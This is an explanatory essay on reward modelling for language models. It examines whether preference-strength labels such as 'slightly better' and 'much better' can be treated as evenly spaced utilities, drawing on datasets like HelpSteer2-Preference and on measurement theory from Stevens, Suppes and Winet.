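# Treating preference-strength labels as evenly spaced utilities in reward modelling

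## Pairwise preferences, reward models and strength levels

Reward modelling is a stage in training language models such as those behind chat assistants. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and then use the scores to improve the language model. Many datasets also record how strongly the person preferred the chosen answer, on a short ordered scale such as "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better". One way to use these strength levels is to code them as 1, 2 and 3 and include the numbers in the reward model's training. Taken literally, this coding treats each step up the scale as the same amount of extra quality, although nobody asked the annotators, the people who make the judgements, whether they meant that.

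The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers can reward correct answers directly when a program can check them, as in mathematics. They use preferences when there is no right answer to check. Lambert's examples, in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, are judging which of two explanations is clearer and which of two tones is kinder.

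### Comparing two answers

A pairwise comparison consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a judgement about which answer is better. In the procedure described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, an annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers sampled from two variants of the model, and has to choose one. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way. OpenAI needed less labelling work per pair for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

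The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally with statistical models of choice. It also warns against treating them as ground truth, since people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Such disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants a single correct label per pair, but the statistical model below depends on it, because the model estimates the size of a preference from how often people share it.

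The reward model usually starts out as a language model itself. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number, typically from the model's internal state at the end of the answer. The reward model scores one answer at a time. To compare answers A and B to a prompt x, one scores both and subtracts:

d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

This difference is the reward gap. A positive gap means that the reward model favours A.

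### From a reward gap to a probability

The link between the gap and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Give each answer a positive strength s, and let the probability that a judge picks A over B be s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). An answer three times as strong as its rival then wins three times in four. Now write each strength as the exponential of a reward, s = e^r, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by s(A). What remains depends on the gap alone:

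P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any gap d into a probability p between 0 and 1. Solving for d gives the log-odds, d = log(p / (1 − p)). A Bradley-Terry reward model therefore measures gaps in units of log-odds.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising the plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), over the dataset. Here σ is the logistic function, and d is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss uses only which answer the annotator preferred, not how strongly they preferred it.

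| Reward gap d | Probability of preferring A | Odds for A | Plain loss if the annotator chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 | 0.05 |

If the annotator had chosen B at a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss would be 1.31, so training adjusts the scores strongly for pairs in the wrong order and only slightly for pairs that already have a wide gap in the right direction. In the table, each step of 1 in the gap multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.7, while the probability rises by 23 points, then 15, then 7. Strength levels that are evenly spaced in log-odds are therefore not evenly spaced in probability, and anyone who calls levels evenly spaced has to say in which unit.

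A loss built only on choices can determine the size of a reward gap because it reflects how often annotators choose each answer. Suppose that annotators prefer answers like A to answers like B in 73 cases out of 100. The average loss over the 100 cases is −0.73 log σ(d) − 0.27 log σ(−d), which is smallest where σ(d) = 0.73, at a gap d of about 1. In practice few people judge any particular pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across similar pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this process as logistic regression on reward differences. When annotators always choose the same side, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best. Choices alone therefore provide little information about how much better an obviously better answer is, which is one reason for wanting a strength label.

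The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about people, and not everyone finds it natural in reward modelling. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that it was originally used to model matches between many players and ask why it should apply to answers written by a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation to a complicated process, useful because it yields a simple loss. Gaps in log-odds are meaningful to the extent that the approximation holds.

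### Why only gaps carry information

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, so the predicted probability that the first answer is preferred stays at 0.73 and the loss does not change. The added amount can differ between prompts, as long as all answers to the same prompt receive the same amount. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) define two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent reward functions imply the same preference probabilities.

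Under Bradley-Terry, the reward has no natural zero, so a raw score of 4 means nothing by itself and is not comparable with a score of 4 on another prompt. OpenAI's researchers chose a zero point for the InstructGPT reward model before using it, shifting its output so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. The reward does have a unit, because multiplying every reward by a constant changes the model's predictions. Doubling every reward, for example, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred from 0.73 to 0.88.

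### How the reward steers the language model

With the reward model finished, the developer samples prompts, lets the language model answer them, and scores the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, the process would drift towards whatever text happens to score well, including text that people would dislike. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

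average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from their starting values. β sets how heavily the objective penalises a given move. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt does not change which language model is best under this objective either.

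Developers can also use comparisons to train a language model in other ways. In rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2 alongside reinforcement learning, the developer draws several answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the language model to imitate it. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues propose, removes the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model, whose probabilities define an implicit reward.

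### Strength levels and the equal-spacing assumption

Suppose an annotator compares answers to the prompt "Why should bread dough rest before baking?" Answer A explains what the yeast and the gluten are doing and says how long to wait. Answer B gives the same explanation but leaves out the time. Answer C claims that resting kills the yeast. The annotator marks A as "slightly better" than B and "significantly better" than C. The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats both comparisons identically, as wins for A, while the strength labels preserve the annotator's judgment that A beats C by more than it beats B.

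Using the levels in a formula requires a level coding, which assigns a number to each level. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, codes "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3. Llama 2's annotators used a similar scale with a fourth and lowest level, "negligibly better/unsure".

The equal-spacing assumption gives such numbers a meaning. Let u(x, y) be the utility of answer y to prompt x, a number for how good the annotator finds it. The assumption is that whenever an annotator prefers A to B at level k,

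u(x, A) − u(x, B) = c × k

with one positive constant c for all levels and all pairs. If the reward is supposed to track utility in Bradley-Terry units, c is a number of log-odds per level. With c = 1 the three levels would correspond to the gaps of 1, 2 and 3 in the table above, and so to preference probabilities of 73%, 88% and 95%.

This assumes much more than order. Order requires only that "significantly better" stand for a larger difference than "better", and "better" for a larger one than "slightly better", so differences of 1, 2 and 10 would satisfy it. Equal spacing requires the step from the first level to the second to be as large as the step from the second to the third. The formula c × k also fixes where the scale starts, which makes "significantly better" exactly three times "slightly better". With differences of 2c, 3c and 4c, the steps would still be equal, but "significantly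 better" would be only twice "slightly better". In the bread example, A is c better than B and 3c better than C, so B is 2c better than C, and an annotator comparing B with C should answer "better". People may answer this way, but the wording of the labels gives no particular reason to expect it.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values carries information, as with finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, differences between values are also comparable, as with degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. A monotone transformation changes numbers in a way that keeps their order but may change their spacing, such as replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 10.

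Developers receive strength levels as ordered words, which form an ordinal scale, so a monotone transformation of their numeric codes loses none of the information in the words. Whether the levels can justifiably be treated as more than ordinal is a question for measurement theory. However, transforming the codes does change the training losses that use them. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), for example, writes the margin that Llama 2 subtracts from the reward gap as a coefficient times a score for the preference level. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the margin is c × k, where c is the coefficient and k is the level. A developer can use such a loss without believing that the levels are evenly spaced utilities, and may choose a coding simply because it trains a good reward model, but the codes affect the loss in the same way regardless.

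### What to do with the levels

A developer with strength labels in hand has to do something with them, and there are four broad options.

One option is to ignore the strength levels and train on the plain loss, which Lambert reports is the most common practice. In its early work on its assistant, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale but still reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model. Meta introduced the margin with Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Ignoring the levels requires no assumption about their spacing, but it treats a missing resting time and a false claim about yeast as equal defects.

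Another approach is to assign numbers to the strength levels and use them as margins, weights on the loss or target probabilities. NVIDIA has continued to use weights, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains its conventional reward models on a loss that counts stronger preferences more heavily. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that these methods don't determine whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one, and that developers must retune the values whenever the scale changes.

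They propose keeping the levels as ordered categories and estimating the spacing between them. The model learns the thresholds at which annotators move from one level to the next, together with the rewards. Equal spacing can then be tested against the data.

The remaining option is to use only the order of the labels, training the model to give pairs marked "significantly better" wider gaps than pairs marked "slightly better" without specifying how much wider. Sun and Shen argue similarly that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, which any monotone transformation of the true reward does. A correct ranking is enough for rejection sampling, which keeps the top-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the size of the gaps, because it weighs the reward against a penalty scaled by β.

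## Collecting strength labels and combining annotators

Before using strength labels in a training loss, the developer has to decide how to ask annotators for them and, if several people judge the same pair, how to combine their answers into one label. Published datasets differ on both points, and common ways of combining answers already treat the strength levels as evenly spaced numbers.

### Scales and their wording

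Early scales did not all measure the same thing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's paper on summarising Reddit posts, labellers used a nine-point scale to rate how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Confidence can differ from strength of preference. A labeller can be certain that a summary with one fewer typo is better, even though the difference is trivial. When comparing two medical answers, the same labeller may not know which is right, even if the wrong one would be dangerous. The Bradley-Terry model allows for neither case, because it equates a wide gap in utility with a near-certain choice.

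In *WebGPT* (2021), a report on a model that answers questions using a web browser, OpenAI had labellers compare two answers on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one answer through "equally good" to "much better" for the other. For training, OpenAI merged "much better" with "better" and gave ties a target probability of 50%. When labellers saw only one answer, they rated it on an absolute scale, with instructions to use "bad" for an answer about as helpful as no answer. That instruction gives the rating a fixed reference point, which a phrase like "slightly better" lacks.

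Anthropic left out comparisons at the weakest preference level before reducing its eight-point labels to binary choices, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The company largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what counted as helpful.

Meta's lowest level for Llama 2, "negligibly better / unsure", can mean that an annotator sees almost no difference between the answers, or that the annotator suspects a large difference but cannot tell which answer is better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta again collected four levels for Llama 3, with "marginally better" as the lowest, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the other two.

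NVIDIA's scale for HelpSteer2-Preference has three levels of preference for each response, coded from −3 to 3 with no 0. Annotators can also choose "neither response is valid" when both responses are so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. NVIDIA kept these options in 2025 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which has more than 40,000 pairs.

| Source | Levels on offer | Tie allowed? | Treatment of weak preferences |
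|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Nine points of confidence | Yes | Kept for training |
| *WebGPT* | "Much better", "better", "equally good" | Yes | Ties became 50% targets |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Eight points | No | Weakest level left out |
| *Llama 2* | "Significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "negligibly better / unsure" | No | Kept, with a smaller margin |
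| Llama 3, as described by Liu and colleagues | As Llama 2, but lowest level "marginally better" | No | Lower two levels discarded |
| Wang and colleagues | "Much better", "better", "slightly better", plus "neither valid" | No | Left out if the annotators' average rounded to 0 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Same as HelpSteer2-Preference | No | Same |

NVIDIA also defined its labels in guidelines that Wang and colleagues reproduce. "Slightly better" is for differences that are minor or a matter of taste, and the two answers must not differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct or only one follows all the instructions. "Better" covers cases in between, such as when both answers are correct but one is clearer.

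Rules like these should make annotators more consistent, but they also change what each level means. In the bread example, the annotator marked A as "slightly better" than B, which left out the resting time. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, an incomplete answer is less correct than a complete one. If the missing time makes B incomplete, the annotator has to choose "better", even though the omission seems trivial. A level then mostly reflects the kind of fault in the worse answer. The guidelines don't make the step from a style fault to a lesser content fault equal to the step from a lesser content fault to a plain error.

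### Forced choices and ties

NVIDIA left out a tie option to reduce what Wang and colleagues call "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make annotators look harder at small differences. The annotators had also rated each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Among pairs with equal ratings, 45.5% still had a consistent preference for one answer, and a tie option might have lost some of those preferences. Wang and colleagues also cite survey research from 2000 in which forced ranking produced more differentiated answers than rating scales did.

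Forced choices need not distort a reward model either. If annotators who see no difference pick at random, each answer wins about half the time, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss fits a gap near zero. Distortion arises when they pick by some other rule. NVIDIA's guidelines tell annotators to prefer the shorter answer when everything else is equal, which deliberately adds a preference for brevity to the data. The data may also contain an accidental preference for the second answer. Annotators preferred it in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and most of that difference came from "slightly better" labels (18.5% against 14.8%). Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, so the cause is uncertain. Some annotators wrote in their justifications that the two answers were equal, although the scale had no option for that.

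Liu and colleagues argue that a tie option makes preference labels less noisy. Suppose that 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. If annotators must choose, the label is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, with an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. If they can also choose a tie, coded 0.5, and 60% choose A while 40% choose the tie, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. In their experiments, replacing some of the training pairs with an equal number of tied pairs improved the reward model.

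The argument requires the labels to average to the true share of people who prefer A, whichever options are on offer. If annotators choose "equally good" to avoid reading two long answers closely, the average moves towards 0.5 and the reward model learns gaps that are too small. NVIDIA wanted to prevent this behaviour. The better design therefore depends on why annotators choose ties, which a developer could find out by asking some of them to look again at the pairs they had tied.

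Many developers, including Anthropic, NVIDIA and Meta (for Llama 3), have in some form removed close pairs after collecting them. In its summarisation work, however, OpenAI found that low-confidence labels were still better to include than to omit, although they improved reward-model accuracy less than high-confidence ones. Close pairs are harder to predict. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs marked "significantly better" and on 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", where guessing would give 50%.

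### How NVIDIA turned several labels into one

OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison for its summarisation data, to label as many comparisons as possible. Where it had enough overlapping labels, taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. NVIDIA instead hired the labelling company Scale AI to have three to five annotators label each pair independently. NVIDIA then processed the labels as follows.

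1. It removed the "neither valid" labels.
2. It kept the three labels closest to one another, to limit the effect of outliers.
3. It dropped the task if those three labels still spanned more than two points. This removed 10% of tasks.
4. It averaged the three labels and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.
5. It excluded tasks whose average rounded to 0 from training. These were 22% of the tasks that remained, and removing them took the total from 9,125 to 7,118.

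Wang and colleagues give the example of a task with the labels −3, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the task fails the spread test and is dropped. If two annotators call the first answer slightly better and one calls the second slightly better, the labels are −1, −1 and 1. These pass the spread test, but their average of −0.33 rounds to 0.

Under these rules, three labels on the same side of the scale always pass step 3, because they cannot span more than two points. A task with five usable labels must have at least three on the same side, so it can never fail, however much the annotators disagree. For example, given the labels −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3, the procedure keeps 1, 2 and 3, records "better" for the second answer, and drops the labels from the two annotators who found the first answer much better.

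Three labels that disagree about the winner pass step 3 only if all of them are "slightly better", and their average always rounds to 0. Step 5 therefore removes every task in which the three remaining annotators disagreed about the winner. NVIDIA removed these tasks because an average near zero indicates low confidence and might add noise to training. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs on which people disagree are the best evidence that a gap is small. Removing them leaves the plain loss with less evidence for distinguishing small gaps from large ones, so a developer has to rely more on the strength codes.

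### Averages and medians

Suppose three annotators prefer the same answer, two with the label 1 ("slightly better") and one with the label 3 ("much better"). The mean is about 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the combined label is "better", which none of them chose. The median, which is the middle label in sorted order, is 1.

The mean comes out at 2 because the codes place "better" exactly halfway between the other two levels. Coding the levels as 1, 4 and 5 instead keeps their order, but the three labels become 1, 1 and 5, with a mean of 2.33. That is closer to 1 than to 4, so the combined label is now "slightly better", although only the assumed spacing has changed. The median gives "slightly better" under both codings and under any other coding that keeps the order. A developer who averages the labels has thus assumed something close to equal spacing before choosing a training loss.

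How much this matters depends on the labels that occur. Three annotators on the same side can give ten different combinations of levels, ignoring order:

| Labels | Rounded mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | **2** | **1** |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 3 | **2** | **3** |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

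The mean and the median differ in two of the ten cases, and in both, the mean moves the label to the middle level. If annotators rarely differ by two levels, switching to the median would change few labels.

The mean also has an advantage, because it can distinguish pairs that have the same median. The labels 1, 1 and 3 probably come from a pair with a larger difference than 1, 1 and 1 do, but both sets have a median of 1. If the levels are roughly evenly spaced, the mean makes better use of the labels, although rounding it loses some of this advantage. A developer can avoid choosing between the mean and the median by training on each annotator's label separately, which also preserves disagreement about which response is better.

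### What the agreement figures measure

Wang and colleagues report how well the annotators agreed at each stage, using a statistic called quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between two annotators' labels. Observed disagreement uses their labels for the same task, while chance disagreement uses labels paired at random, keeping each annotator's overall mix of labels. Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

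Squaring the distance between labels makes large disagreements count more. With the evenly spaced codes 1, 2 and 3, a disagreement between "slightly better" and "better" counts as 1, and one between "slightly better" and "much better" counts as 4. With the codes 1, 2 and 10, the same disagreements would count as 1 and 81. The calculation assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, so a high kappa is not evidence that they are.

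For the raw labels, kappa was 0.489, which Wang and colleagues describe as moderate. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three closest labels and dropped tasks with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they removed averages of 0. They take the first rise as a sign that removing outliers effectively improves agreement, and the final value as a sign of good reliability.

Some rise was inevitable, because the filters select labels that are close together. A simple calculation suggests how large it could be. If three annotators ignored the answers and each picked one of the six preference options uniformly at random, 60 of the 216 equally likely outcomes would pass the spread test. In those 60, the average squared distance between two labels on the same task is 1.47, against 8.6 for labels paired at random, so kappa is 0.83. Removing the six outcomes that average to 0 raises it to 0.86.

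| Stage | Reported kappa | Kappa with three random annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 0.489 | 0 |
| After the spread filter | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After removing averages of 0 | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The random figures would change if the imaginary annotators favoured some options, and they also depend on how one treats the missing 0. If two opposite "slightly better" labels count as one step apart instead of two, the filtered values are 0.76 and 0.77. Either way, random labels can produce a kappa that most people would call strong, because the filters leave mainly tasks whose three labels are on the same side of the scale. Distances between the two sides are so much larger than distances within a side that disagreement about strength hardly affects kappa.

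Before filtering, NVIDIA's annotators agreed well above chance, with a kappa of 0.489, and removing mistaken labels may well produce better training data. But the filtered values are very weak evidence of whether annotators agree on strength. The raw value is more informative, though it also combines agreement about the winner with agreement about the level. The same caution applies to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which reports a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering and credits it to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to the filtering.

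Agreement also depends on which pairs a dataset contains. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agree more often when the two answers are clearly different, so discarding close pairs raises agreement even if annotators judge no better. For OpenAI's summaries, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, which suggests that part of the disagreement arose because one person had noticed something another had missed.

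### When annotators use the same words differently

So far, "much better" has counted the same whichever annotator chose it. Survey researchers have long known that people use rating scales differently, and they call these habits response styles. Some respondents favour the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle, largely regardless of the question. One annotator's "much better" may therefore stand for the same difference as another's "better".

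In HelpSteer3-Preference, two annotator workforces may have used the strength scale differently. The combined labels in the general, science and coding subsets cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those in the multilingual subset cluster around 0. *HelpSteer3-Preference* offers two possible explanations. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the first three subsets, may have trained them to make strong judgements, whereas the multilingual annotators came from another company, Translated. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less.

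Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels cluster around 0. The coding subset drew its prompts from the same collection of user conversations as the multilingual subset, but shows the pattern more strongly. Averaging probably also contributes to the peaks at "better", since six of the ten combinations in the table above round to 2. The distributions could reflect differences in scale use, differences in the answers, or both.

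In its summarisation work, OpenAI set a separate confidence cut-off for each labeller, above which its researchers expected the labeller's choices to match their own 80% of the time. They used only labels above these cut-offs to decide which reward model was best, so an 8 could count as confident from one labeller but not from another. This corrects for skill as well as scale use, because a less accurate labeller needs a higher cut-off even if both labellers mean the same thing by an 8.

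A more general remedy is to estimate separate thresholds for each annotator. Suppose one annotator switches from "better" to "much better" when the latent difference between two answers passes 1.5, and another switches at 3. A pair with a difference of 2 is "much better" to the first and "better" to the second. A model that includes both thresholds can treat these labels as consistent, without treating either annotator as an outlier. Without separate thresholds, the strength assigned to the pair depends partly on who judged it.

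Estimating several thresholds for each annotator takes many labels per person. More than 6,400 annotators worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 40,476 samples with three to five labels each. That is roughly 20 to 30 labels per annotator, few enough that one would have to assume annotators are broadly similar and let the data move each person's thresholds only a little from the average. Anthropic's 2022 data would have suited the method better, because about 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the comparisons, or thousands each.

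Another remedy avoids estimating thresholds by comparing strength labels only within one annotator's work. If an annotator labels one pair "much better" and another "slightly better", the model learns that the first gap should be wider. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. In its experiments, the annotators' stated levels gave only a small and statistically insignificant improvement, while agreement between annotators gave a larger one. The method needs a record of who gave each label, and it gets no information about strength from an annotator who uses the same level every time.

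Developers can also try to give the words a common meaning in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. A training loss can use that number directly. The levels are then evenly spaced in probability but not in log-odds, since preference shares of 50%, 75% and 100% correspond to log-odds of 0, about 1.1 and infinity. Annotators may find it hard to estimate what share of people would prefer an answer, and those who overestimate how widely others share their taste will choose levels that are too strong.

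All of these remedies assume that each annotator uses the scale the same way over time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes the risk of "labeler drift", in which the criteria people apply gradually shift. To monitor this, OpenAI included in most batches comparisons between human-written reference summaries and summaries from one fixed model, and found that the rate at which labellers preferred each kind stayed roughly constant. But this check measured only which summary labellers preferred, so it would not detect a labeller who kept choosing the same winners while slowly using the top of the scale more often.

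## What an ordered scale says about utility differences

Averaging three annotators' labels requires a number for each level, and so does any training loss that uses the labels. Psychologists and economists studying loudness, intelligence and happiness argued about when such numbers are meaningful long before reward models existed, and their results apply here. The order of the levels does not determine the sizes of the differences between them. But if people can consistently compare those differences, their comparisons determine the sizes almost completely.

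### Scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone could measure human sensation. After years of debate its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what measurement is. In response, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement broadly as the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, with different rules producing different types of scale. A scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers would leave it as useful as before.

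| Scale | What the measurer can establish | Permissible change of the numbers | Statistics this allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Sameness | Any one-to-one relabelling | Counts, mode | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Also greater or less | Any that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also equality of differences | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Mean, standard deviation | Degrees Celsius |
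| Ratio | Also equality of ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Coefficient of variation | Weight |

Strength levels are ordinal under this classification. An annotator who picks "better" over "slightly better" has judged one difference to be larger than some others, but has not judged any two steps to be equal. Stevens would allow the median of several labels, but he wrote that means are in error to the extent that successive intervals are unequal in size.

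Even spacing between the labels on a form is no evidence that the utility differences between them are equal. The eight-point scale in Lambert's lecture runs in an evenly spaced row from "A>>>B" at 1 to "B>>>A" at 8. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, illustrate the problem with a spring balance. A manufacturer can always mark the pointer's position for two known weights and divide the dial between them into equal parts. If people could only rank objects by mass, the same dial would still give only ordinal readings. The scale type depends only on what the readings stand for. Narens (1981) warns more generally that anyone who assumes a scale type for a variable has implicitly made empirical assumptions about that variable.

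### Meaningful statements and the recoding problem

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the numbers. Suppes (1959) had already proposed this criterion in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*.

Their example is temperature. Suppose that yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, with a ratio of 1.15. "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is therefore meaningless without a named scale. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the maxima on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

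The test also applies to strength labels. Suppose a new system is rated "significantly" better than an old one in one comparison and "slightly" worse in four. A developer adds up the label codes, counting wins as positive and losses as negative, to see whether the new system is better on balance.

| Codes for "slightly better", "better", "significantly better" | One win | Four losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
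| 1, 2, 3 | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 6 | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | +2.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | +4 | −8 | −4 |

Every coding in the table preserves the order of the levels, but the new system is worse under some codings and better under others. If the levels give only an order, the claim that the new system is better on balance is not meaningful in Suppes and Zinnes's sense, because the annotators' judgements are compatible with either the claim or its opposite.

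The codings 1, 2, 3 and 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 both have equal steps of 1, but four small losses outweigh one large win only under the first. The sign of the total therefore depends on where the scale starts as well as on its spacing. Strength levels describe differences in utility, which have a natural zero where there is no difference. Multiplying the codes by a constant, as in 10, 20, 30, keeps the ratios between those differences the same, but adding a constant changes them, so level codes used in sums have to form a ratio scale.

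The new system lost four of the five comparisons, its median result is a slight loss, and its only win was at a higher level than any of its losses. These statements hold under every recoding, but none of them determines which system gives people more utility overall.

The same problem can affect a reward model. Suppose the new system mainly writes longer answers, and length is the only difference the reward model can detect in these five pairs. If the training loss weights each pair by its code, the reward model learns to penalise length under the codes 1, 2, 3 and to reward it under 1, 2, 6.

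### How comparing differences fixes utility

In economics, ordinalism is the doctrine that accepts only ordinal utility functions, which represent the order of preferences and nothing more. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) identify the philosopher Patrick Suppes with the main departure from this doctrine. Suppes held that utility functions can also represent differences in preference while remaining connected to people's choices. Suppes and Winet (1955) provide the mathematical support for this position in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*.

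Suppes and Winet assume that one person can judge both which of two alternatives she prefers and whether the difference between x and y is greater than the difference between z and w. They state eleven axioms about these judgements. In words, and applied to answers, the axioms require the following.

- The person can compare any two answers and any two differences, and both kinds of comparison are transitive: if one difference is no greater than a second, and the second no greater than a third, the first is no greater than the third.
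- Only the size of a difference matters, so the difference between A and B equals the difference between B and A, and replacing an answer with an equally good one changes nothing.
- If B lies between A and C in quality, the difference between A and B is smaller than the difference between A and C.
- Adjacent differences add up consistently. Take A, B, C in order of quality and D, E, F likewise. If A to B is no greater than D to E, and B to C is no greater than E to F, then A to C is no greater than D to F.
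- Between any two answers there is another exactly halfway in quality. If one difference is smaller than another, there is also an answer that cuts the larger one down while leaving it at least as large as the smaller one.
- No difference is infinitely small compared with another. Enough equal steps, each no larger than the small difference, will cover the large one. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean axiom.

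These requirements let us build a utility scale by repeated halving. We assign 0 to a poor answer and 1 to a good one. The answer halfway between them gets 0.5, and the answers halfway along each half get 0.25 and 0.75. By continuing to halve, we can place any other answer between two marks as close together as we like. The adding axiom ensures that different routes to the same answer give it the same utility.

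The only arbitrary choices in this procedure are which answers get 0 and 1. Suppes and Winet prove that if φ₁ and φ₂ are two utility functions that both fit the person's judgements, then

φ₁(x) = α φ₂(x) + β, with α > 0

The judgements thus determine utility except for its unit α and its zero β, so utility is on an interval scale. Subtracting one utility from another cancels β and leaves only α free. Utility differences are therefore on a ratio scale, which adding up strength codes requires, and the sign of the developer's total would not depend on the choice of unit.

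The standard treatment is in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971). They reach the same conclusion but replace the midpoint requirement with a different one. Whenever one difference is larger than another, some answer must divide the larger difference into two parts, one of them equal to the smaller difference.

The theorem requires people only to rank differences, not to say that one is twice another. It also makes the equal-spacing assumption a factual claim, because once these rankings have fixed a person's utilities, her levels either correspond to equal steps or they don't.

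Suppes and Winet proposed several ways to obtain the judgements. In one, an experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a floor waxer, then offers to exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she exchanges the toaster, she presumably values the improvement from toaster to waffle iron at least as much as the improvement from waxer to blender. The method requires that the appliances neither complement nor compete with one another. They also suggested comparing how much money a person would pay for each of two improvements, and described a related method based on gambles.

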